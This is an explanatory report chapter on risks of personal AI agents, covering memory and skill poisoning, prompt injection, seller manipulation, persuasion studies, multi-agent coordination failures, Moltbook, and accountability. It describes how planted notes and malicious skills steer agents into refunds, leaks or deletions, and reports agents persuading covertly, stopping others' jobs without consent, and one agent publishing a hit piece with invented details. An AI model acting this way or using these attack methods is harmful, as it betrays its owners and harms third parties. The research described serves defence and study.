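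If Ana runs a local model and her use falls under the household exemption, no model provider holds the note either, and Ben has nobody to send a GDPR deletion request to. He can still ask Ana to delete it, but she would have to find the allergy in her agent's long-term notes and daily logs.

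## Manipulation of agents and of their users

Ana's agent would use the note about Ben's allergy the same way even if the note were false, so anyone who can get a false note into the file can influence what the agent does later. This is one form of manipulation, which means steering someone's decision by misleading them or exploiting a weakness they haven't noticed. An agent can be manipulated through emails and web pages or by the sellers and websites it deals with, and it can also manipulate its own owner. Honest argument isn't manipulation, but experiments on persuasion often measure honest and dishonest influence together.

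### Why agents obey strangers

A harness can label the parts of a model's input, for example by marking an email as an email. But models learn from examples to follow instructions, so a label only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, describe an agent whose owner asks it to summarise a web page. The page contains hidden instructions to disclose information instead. If the model treats these as part of its task, the agent starts working towards the attacker's goal, and each later step may look reasonable.

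Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data through separate channels. That is much harder with a language model, which has to interpret an email as language to answer it.

Memory makes a single success last. Suppose an agent reads one hostile message every morning, and each has a 1% chance of working, so that the chance of at least one success in 100 days is again about 63%. If the agent starts each day with a clean memory, a success spoils only that day, and the owner can expect one bad day in the 100. If the first success leaves a false note that affects every later day, the expected number of bad days is

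100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

An owner who checked the notes every ten days and removed everything false would bring that down to about five.

### What poisoned files do

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens once hostile content is in an agent's files. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with a working Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. In half of their 12 scenarios the agent could leak private data, such as a passport scan, and in the rest it could do something hard to reverse, such as refunding customers or permanently deleting emails. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

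The researchers poisoned one kind of file at a time: knowledge files, which hold the agent's long-term notes; identity files, which describe the agent and its owner; or capability files, which are its skills. In most tests, they triggered the harmful action in a later session.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with clean files | Poisoned skills | Poisoned identity | Poisoned knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
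| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

False notes worked by making a dangerous action look normal. Before anyone had tampered with its files, an agent asked for confirmation before issuing a batch of refunds. After someone planted a note describing such refunds as routine, it issued them without asking.

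Skills are also dangerous because they can include code that the computer runs without the model reading it. One skill looked up internet addresses correctly while deleting the agent's entire workspace in the background. Opus 4.6 acted on only 3.3% of the harmful instructions written in a skill's text, but it ran the harmful code every time. A more careful model doesn't help much if it doesn't read the code, though GPT-5.4 sometimes opened the scripts and refused to run them.

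The researchers poisoned the files themselves, by sending the agent prompts and installing skills. Their figures therefore show how much harm poisoned files can do, but not how often a stranger would manage to poison them. The models they tested have since been replaced, but newer ones can still cause harm. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four newer models harmless requests in scenarios designed to expose failures, and between 7.6% and 31.6% of the scenarios ended in harm.

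### Opinions from a comment section

Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper prepared for a web conference in May 2027, tested whether strangers could bias an agent's memory through social media. They built a small social network from public Reddit discussions and had an OpenClaw agent summarise its popular posts every day. The attacker's comments gave an opinion about a brand, a celebrity rumour, a policy or a politician, and contained no instructions. The attacker also wrote the skill that the agent used to summarise posts, and this skill favoured the attacker's comments when selecting what to save.

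Later, the researchers asked the agent about the same subjects. On six smaller models, the share of answers that favoured the attacker's view rose from 17.9% with a clean memory to 97.9% with the saved opinions. On GPT-5.5, it rose from 41.8% to 91.0%. The saved opinions also affected the agent's email drafts. Even when a user had stated the opposite view, GPT-5.5 weakened the user's view in at least 87% of drafts on each kind of subject.

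Existing filters look for instructions, so they missed the attack. One filter that used a language model flagged every comment in a comparison set containing explicit commands, but only seven of the 7,000 comments that merely gave opinions. The skill also passed eight skill scanners and the checks at ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill store.

But the attack depended on the owner installing that skill. When the researchers removed the skill's special rules in a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only 3% to 22% of answers leaned the attacker's way, depending on the subject. On average that was no more than with a clean memory, so the comments had no measurable effect on their own. Owners do install skills written by strangers, and the quality of these skills varies. According to Wang, Ba and colleagues, the technology company Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public skills,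 though vulnerabilities are usually mistakes rather than deliberate traps.

Models were somewhat harder to mislead on topics covered in their training data. Seo and colleagues planted support for well-known conspiracy theories about historical events, and only 28% of answers followed it. When they replaced the familiar names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63%. An agent is therefore probably easiest to bias on topics its model's training data barely covered, such as a local election or a choice between two plumbers.

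### Guarding a memory that has to learn

The obvious defence is to stop the agent from changing its own files freely. Wang, Tu and colleagues told their agents to be cautious about such changes and wait for the owner's approval. The average share of malicious changes that the agents accepted fell from 87% to 5%. (The paper's abstract says that the defence blocked 97% of them, but a fall from 87% to 5% is a reduction of about 94%.) The average share of legitimate changes they accepted also fell, from 100% to about 6%.

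Letting an agent update its memory creates a dilemma, because it can then learn falsehoods as well as facts. A note that the electrician has a new bank account is useful if true, but the owner could lose money if it is false, and the agent can't tell which from the note alone. An agent could record where each note came from and trust the owner's words more than a web page. But owners also want their agents to learn from other people's messages, for example when an airline changes a flight. In everyday use, an owner could approve the changes that the agent held back, so the practical drawback might be constant interruptions rather than a memory that can't change.

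Filters that inspect each note as the agent saves it interrupt owners less, but they raise false alarms. Seo and colleagues built one that caught 82.1% of the planted notes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. If ten notes in 10,000 were planted, the filter would catch about eight of them and also flag 559 harmless notes. Only one alarm in 70 would be real, and an owner would soon stop reading them.

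Checking what the agent is about to do worked better than adding warnings to its memory. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Wang, Tu and colleagues, a security checklist before each action cut the success rate of attacks through false notes from 89.2% to 17.5%, while adding safety facts to the memory file cut it only to 35.8%. The checklist had little effect on poisoned skills, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time because their code bypassed it. Blocking those skills requires limits outside the model, such as a sandbox or signed code. GAAP, which controls only disclosure, could block disclosure of the passport scan but not the refunds.

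Stored memories can make an agent behave worse even when they are all true. Zhang and colleagues found that memories doubled the rate of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user at the expense of the truth. They also tested whether personal traits stored in memory affected unrelated work. For example, a note that the owner is impatient can lead the agent to choose less safe settings for a professional task. Such failures rose from 5.1% without memory to more than 50% with it.

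Their remedy, MemGate, is a small neural network that weakens retrieved notes that don't suit the current request. With GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, it reduced leaks of private facts into unrelated tasks from 27.0% to 3.5%, while the agent's score on a standard memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. MemGate avoids part of the dilemma because it filters notes only when the agent reads them, so the agent can keep learning. But it doesn't check whether notes are true, so a relevant falsehood could still get through.

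### Sellers and websites

A seller doesn't need to poison an agent's memory if an ordinary sales pitch works. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. An order that lacks anything the customer requires is worth nothing. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P

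where *V* is the value of a suitable order, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

In some runs, a business's description included invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or text made to look like instructions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the more aggressive fake instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two open-weight models small enough to run at home, fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models were also especially susceptible to fake awards and reviews.

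Honest sellers could exploit a more basic weakness. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, even though the competing offers were just as good. This bias could wipe out the savings from comparing many offers. In the repair example, an agent that collected 27 quotes but accepted the first would pay an average of $100, the same as if it had asked one firm, instead of $81.43. Sellers would also gain more from answering quickly than from cutting prices.

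In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A harness could probably fix the preference for early offers by collecting offers until a deadline and giving them to the model together, but poor choices from a long list may be harder to fix.

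Websites can also mislead agents through their layout. *SusBench* (2025) tests whether agents avoid deceptive designs, often called dark patterns, which push visitors into choices that benefit the site. The researchers added them to 55 real websites and tested five agents on 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza or booking a bus. They also gave some of the tasks to 29 people, mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online. The people avoided 67.5% of the designs, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

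| Deceptive design | People who avoided it | Agents that avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information, such as an extra fee behind a link | 18% | 8–15% |
| An option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| An advert disguised as part of the page | 60% | 45–84% |
| A pop-up advert | 86% | 66–100% |
| Wording that makes the visitor feel guilty | 85% | 83–97% |
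| A more prominent button for the site's preferred choice | 100% | 95–100% |

The differences between people and individual agents were not statistically significant. Emotional pressure and bright buttons rarely worked on people or agents, but subtle designs such as a pre-ticked box worked on most. Similarly, agents in Liu's 2026 benchmark mostly ignored sponsored labels but filled in unnecessary fields marked "recommended". Some participants in SusBench said that they dismissed such things by reflex, without reading. Agents can read every word, but the agents of 2025 got no better results from doing so.

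An agent's vulnerability to deception also depends on how it reads a page. Agents that received the page's code as well as a screenshot could find a barely visible button for closing a pop-up, but some of them mistook adverts for real buttons, apparently because the word "Advertisement" lay outside the piece of code they were looking at. Agents that saw only the screenshot tended to miss the close button but recognise the adverts. A site's designer could therefore create a deception that only some agents would fall for and that a human visitor would never notice.

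A seller could also test thousands of sales pitches in private on a popular model, then use the best one on every customer whose agent runs that model. Human customers differ more from one another than agents running the same model do, and they would notice thousands of attempts to persuade them.

### Persuasion in one conversation

An agent can also steer its owner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared each change in rating with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

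| Human persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human writing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

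The models also affected how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the comparison group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by only 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All of the participants had also agreed to a long conversation about politics, which few people choose to have with a chatbot.

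### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the payment at the end.

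The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on support could be zero.

One reason is that many people never encountered the arguments. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised the subject with only a third of the group it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw the subject mentioned.

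Being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who encountered it because of the experiment was therefore about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missing half the audience explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap between the covert and open effects. The remaining factor of five arises because each mention persuaded people so little. The typical covert conversation included 54 words about the payment, compared with 212 in the open one. People who were likely to encounter more of the arguments did not change their minds more.

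Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more users.

### What years of memory might add

These results are reassuring about chatbots, but a personal agent has more opportunities to influence its user. Velez's chatbot needed a suitable conversation, and Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude. An agent that prepares a morning briefing has an opportunity every day, because it chooses which news to include and which emails to put first, and its owner may never see what it left out.

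It is much less clear that knowing someone well makes an agent more persuasive. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some had a model that remembered the earlier conversations, some had one with a profile from a survey, and the rest had one with no information about them. People felt closer to the model as the days passed, but memory made no difference to this. There were signs that people whose model remembered earlier conversations disclosed more over time and accepted more of its plausible suggestions, but the researchers did not correct these exploratory findings for the number of comparisons they made.

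Using personal details can even make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), 407 people faced a fictional decision they knew nothing about, with an assistant that argued against the experts. The most persuasive version of the assistant had a neutral tone and did not tailor its arguments to the user.

Five days is a short time, though, and none of these assistants was learning how to persuade a particular person. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that does, recording the user's current level of trust, the concessions made in earlier negotiations, and which strategies worked over several years of conversations. No experiment has yet followed real owners for that long. In the eight-week study, the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

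Persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure. A chatbot has to change its user's mind to change what the user does, but an agent can book a sponsored hotel or soften the argument in a letter without changing its owner's opinions. An owner who checks every booking and letter could catch this, but would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

### One company or many owners

Meta can update every Muse at once, which helps when researchers discover a new form of prompt injection but could also let the company bias every Muse with one new instruction. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recall, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the insertions were so clumsy. If a subtler instruction shifted opinion by one percentage point among 50 million users, half a million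 people would change sides.

A biased skill reaches only the people who install it, but it can affect each of their agents far more. Self-hosted agents are more exposed because their owners can install any skill they like. Owners who choose a small model for privacy may also get one that is easier to fool, as the two small models in the simulated market were.

Running the harness at home protects an owner from instructions a company gives its own app, but not from bias the company trained into the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive models, their suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. More suppliers would weaken that influence. With an open-weight model, anyone can also test the same weights everyone else uses.

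Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by regularly sending a model the same questions and comparing the answers, since the persuasion has to appear in what the model writes. This is harder with personal agents, whose answers depend on private memories. An auditor could create fictional owners with different histories, but would still miss a false note planted in one person's files. Only the owner can look for that, and owners of dots can't yet view individual memories.

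## What happens when many personal agents interact

Agents can resist every attempt to mislead them and serve their owners well, yet together produce a result that none of the owners wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that making each agent faithful to its user cannot prevent this, because the users' interests may diverge. They describe three ways groups of agents fail.

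Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, as long as everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for letting an ambulance past, where drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

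Agents conflict when they have different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for some owners without being worse for any. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later and cancel the rest. If many assistants do this, the restaurants look full and nobody can book.

Collusion is cooperation that harms others, between parties that should be competing. Software can learn to keep prices high even if nobody tells it to. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and in areas with two competing stations their margins rose by 28%.

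### Four agents and one resource

A small game shows how a conflict can arise without any mistakes. Suppose that four owners share a resource, such as an internet connection, that becomes less useful the more the group uses it. Each agent chooses an amount *x* and earns

x(100 − T)

where *T* is the total that all four use. If the other three use *S* between them, the agent earns *x*(100 − *S* − *x*), which is highest when *x* = (100 − *S*)/2. When all four agents follow this rule, *S* is 3*x*, so each uses 20. Total use is 80, each agent earns 20 × 20 = 400, and the group earns 1,600.

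One agent acting for all four owners would instead maximise *T*(100 − *T*). It would use 50 in total and earn 2,500, or 625 for each owner if it divided the resource equally.

All four owners would prefer that result, but no agent can reach it alone. An agent that cuts its use to 12.5 while the others stay at 20 earns only 344. If the others have cut their use to 12.5, it can earn 977 by using 31.25. More capable agents would not solve the problem, since they would only find the selfish answer more reliably. The problem gets worse with more owners, and a group of 16 separate agents would earn just 554 in total.

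Owners whose agents run on the same model might escape the trap. If each agent could count on the others to choose the same amount as itself, it would maximise *x*(100 − 4*x*) and use 12.5. Hammond and colleagues point out that some decision theorists recommend this reasoning to players who are very similar. There is little evidence that current models follow it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four simpler games of this kind, in every combination, including each model with itself. All but the oldest, GPT-4o, nearly always made the selfish choice.

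Similar agents can also all do the same thing when the group needs them to differ. In one test from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of nine agents could finish its eight jobs only if at least six chose option A and at least two chose option B. Giving each agent in a group a different random number barely changed the overall share choosing A, but it made the choices within groups more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

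### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with a shared one in 77 simulated scenarios where a shared resource could not fully satisfy several users' requests. Either a single coordinator acted for all the users, or each user had their own agent, with or without the ability to message the other agents. The researchers used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

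In the four settings, researchers shared a budget for overnight computing, programmers shared a queue for adding their changes to a program before a deadline, urgent patients shared a clinic's full calendar, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking. The table gives results for the two Claude models in the first three settings, where separate agents could message one another.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, an agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, an agent each |
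|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' queue: value of changes added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The coordinator also did better in the nine scenarios where safety was at stake, such as one in which a user had to eat early because of a medicine.

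Most of these failures looked different from the greed in the resource game. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four users to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but when that agent paid, it had the message in its context in only 47% to 67% of cases. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of these runs.

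In the computing-budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so some owners may still object to a result that is better for the group.

Simple changes often closed the gap. At the clinic, the researchers told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators, which had no such instructions. In the group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

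The study is therefore good evidence that separate agents coordinate badly by default, but not that bad coordination is unavoidable. Language models helped write the scenarios and judged whether agents had consent or made things up, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that helpful rules may not exist where strangers' agents meet on a system that nobody designed for them.

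### Whose interests count

A shared agent has to decide how to divide what it gains. In the resource game, it could give all 50 units to one owner and the group would still earn 2,500. The other three would earn nothing, though each could have earned 400 with their own agent. In the computing scenarios, the researchers settled such questions by assigning a value to every job. With a real coordinator, someone would have to decide whether Ana's deadline matters more than Ben's, and that person or company would have much the same power as the owner of a platform agent. The coordinator would also have to see everyone's requests, including the private reasons for them.

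Separate agents could bargain instead. If the four agents agreed to use 12.5 each, every owner would earn 625 instead of 400. The agreement would have to be binding, since an agent that broke it could earn its owner 977. A penalty of more than 352 would make breaking it unprofitable.

Tewolde and colleagues tested several methods of making cooperation worthwhile in four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can give up one point so that the other player gets two. Both score higher if both give than if neither does, but each scores higher by keeping the point, whatever the other does. The table shows how far each method moved the average result across the four games from universal selfishness (0%) towards full cooperation (100%).

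| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a record of their past choices | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can allow to choose for them, by published rules | 70% |
| A contract that moves points between players depending on what they do | 80% |

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. When the researchers simulated users switching to the more successful models, the last three arrangements all reached at least 99%. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can cooperate under these arrangements, but cooperation is not guaranteed, because universal selfishness is also a stable outcome.

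In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied agreements that take longer to carry out. Two agents crossed a board of coloured squares and paid for each step with a chip of the same colour. Each held mostly chips of one colour, so it often needed the other to pay for a step. Across six models, agents without contracts failed to keep an average of 32% of their promises to pay. Software-enforced contracts raised the pair's joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

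On boards where one agent could finish alone and the other could not, the dependent agent earned 68% more with enforced contracts written in code, and the stronger one did about as well as before. Contracts in ordinary language were less useful, even when a second model interpreted them. On boards where each agent needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with enforced code contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract. Agents often turned down further trades because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

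These experiments used small games with known scores, and Wyse and colleagues always paired a model with itself. Personal agents would often have to agree on things that are harder to put into code, such as whether a guest's dessert is safe for Ben. Someone also has to enforce the agreement, for example by holding a deposit, so owners who run their agents at home would depend on an outside party.

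Binding agreements can also harm people who have no part in them. Suppose the four agents in the resource game work for sellers, *x* is the quantity each one sells, and 100 − *T* is the price. The agreement that raises their joint earnings from 1,600 to 2,500 also raises the price from 20 to 50, so the sellers' successful cooperation is collusion at their customers' expense.

### Tasks that nobody checks

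Agents that share a goal can still leave an important part of a job undone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine (one manager and eight programmers). In one task, the agents had to build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

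Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27, at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose how much safety to give up to lower that cost.

Teams of agents gave up more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing one agent is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

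Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation also fitted the recommender less well.

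Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. Teams with both scored 32 points higher on the sepsis task than ordinary teams.

In these teams, all nine agents had the same goal, model and manager, like the staff of a single employer. The basic problem probably also affects agents with different owners, which have even less reason to check the group's result. If the agents of Ana, Ben and Chloe book a restaurant together, each could assume that another will mention the peanuts. The inactive agents in the computing scenarios also fit this pattern. The size of the gap does not apply to other settings, as it varied from 1 to 59 points between models on a single task.

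This remedy is harder to apply to personal agents. An employer can put one agent in charge of the rest, but Ana's agent has no authority over Ben's unless Ben agrees. Having a leader also doesn't always help. Adding one improved results in the computing scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, but letting only a leader pay for group orders worked no better than running the task again. A restaurant's booking service could instead wait to confirm a group's order until every guest's agent had answered a question about allergies, so no owner would have to give up control to another.

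### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened on 28 January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Its agents mostly run on OpenClaw, and they post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. The site soon had 1.5 million registered agents, but *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by the cloud security company Wiz, traces them to 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. By 6 June the site listed 2.9 million, of which only about 207,000 were "human-verified".

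Even fewer agents were active at any one time. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that about 185,000 agents had posted or commented by early October. The number active each week peaked at nearly 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

Wiz found these ownership figures because Moltbook had left its database open. The site's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said AI wrote all its code. That code contained a database key that any visitor could find, and the database had no rules limiting what the key could do. Anyone could read 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other services. Anyone could also rewrite posts, so an attacker could have placed hostile instructions in front of thousands of agents at once. Moltbook fixed the flaws about three hours after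 Wiz first contacted it.

The site became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. It had no way to check that an AI had written them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li measured each account's irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3.

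Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). None of the six viral phenomena Li traced started with a clearly autonomous account.

Timing is only indirect evidence of who wrote a post. An agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night will post irregularly even without prompting, and a person can schedule their own posts at regular intervals. Li also found that irregular posters were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown. But owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the order of return may show which owners were paying attention rather than which ones wrote the posts.

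At least one prominent account was almost certainly automated. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes eudaemon_0, which made 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Some of its comments were more than 500 characters long and arrived thousandths of a second apart, too fast for a person to type. But it wrote mostly about trust between agents, a subject close to the security tool it was building for its user. The dispute over how much humans wrote is partly about what counts as writing, since an owner can type a post, ask for one, or give an agent the job and personality that lead to it.

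The agents did not converse much. In discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that comments on Moltbook mostly went one way, while Reddit users replied to one another much more. But agents did affect each other. According to *MoltNet* (2026), they posted more after receiving many upvotes, picked up the norms of each community and objected when others broke them. This is evidence from ordinary use that habits can spread between agents, as Ash's "constitution" spread to Jarvis in the two-week trial.

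Moltbook is much weaker evidence about whether personal agents serve a group well, because its agents seldom had to divide anything scarce and their owners had no common task with a measurable result. It neither confirms nor contradicts the losses that Paliskara and colleagues found.

Moltbook shows how agents with separate owners can come to depend on one company. Thousands of people ran their own copies of OpenClaw, with their own files and instructions, but a single faulty database exposed all their Moltbook accounts. Meta, which also makes Muse, bought the site on 10 March and now sets the rules for how self-hosted agents interact there.

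## Accountability for what an agent does

An ordinary Moltbook user who wanted to complain about one of the site's agents had no way to find its owner. Wiz could link agents to owners only because the site had left its database open. Anyone harmed by an agent faces three separate problems. Attribution means establishing which agent did something and who was behind it. Answerability means somebody has to explain what happened and answer questions about it. Liability means somebody has to pay for the damage. When a shop assistant drops a box on a customer's foot, the customer can see who did it, the manager has to explain, and the shop or its insurer pays, but someone harmed by an agent may solve one of these problems without solving the others.

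### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands it is involved. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and blamed his decision on insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent had searched the web for personal information about him and that the post presented invented details as fact.

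Anyone could see which account had published the post, but not who ran the account. Shambaugh found from its public GitHub activity that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, he treats this pattern as good evidence that software was acting without a person at the keyboard. The pattern doesn't show whether a person had told the software to retaliate against critics. The agent's own statements didn't settle this, because in one comment it attributed some guidance to its operator but also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

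The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to a later post on The Shamblog, they had set up an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them. When it reported the angry reaction to its post, they told it to act more professionally. They did not explain why they had left it running for another six days.

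The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to attack anyone. Shambaugh, the target of the post, estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person had pretended to be an AI. He had no record of the agent's activity outside GitHub, and the operator could have invented the file.

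In each of these cases a person was responsible for the account, but it is unclear how much that person was at fault, which can decide a lawsuit. In the United States, a private individual who sues for defamation generally has to show at least that the defendant was careless about the truth, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An operator who never read the post could deny knowing about it. Shambaugh would also have needed to learn the operator's name, perhaps by suing an unnamed defendant and asking a court to order GitHub to hand over the account's records.

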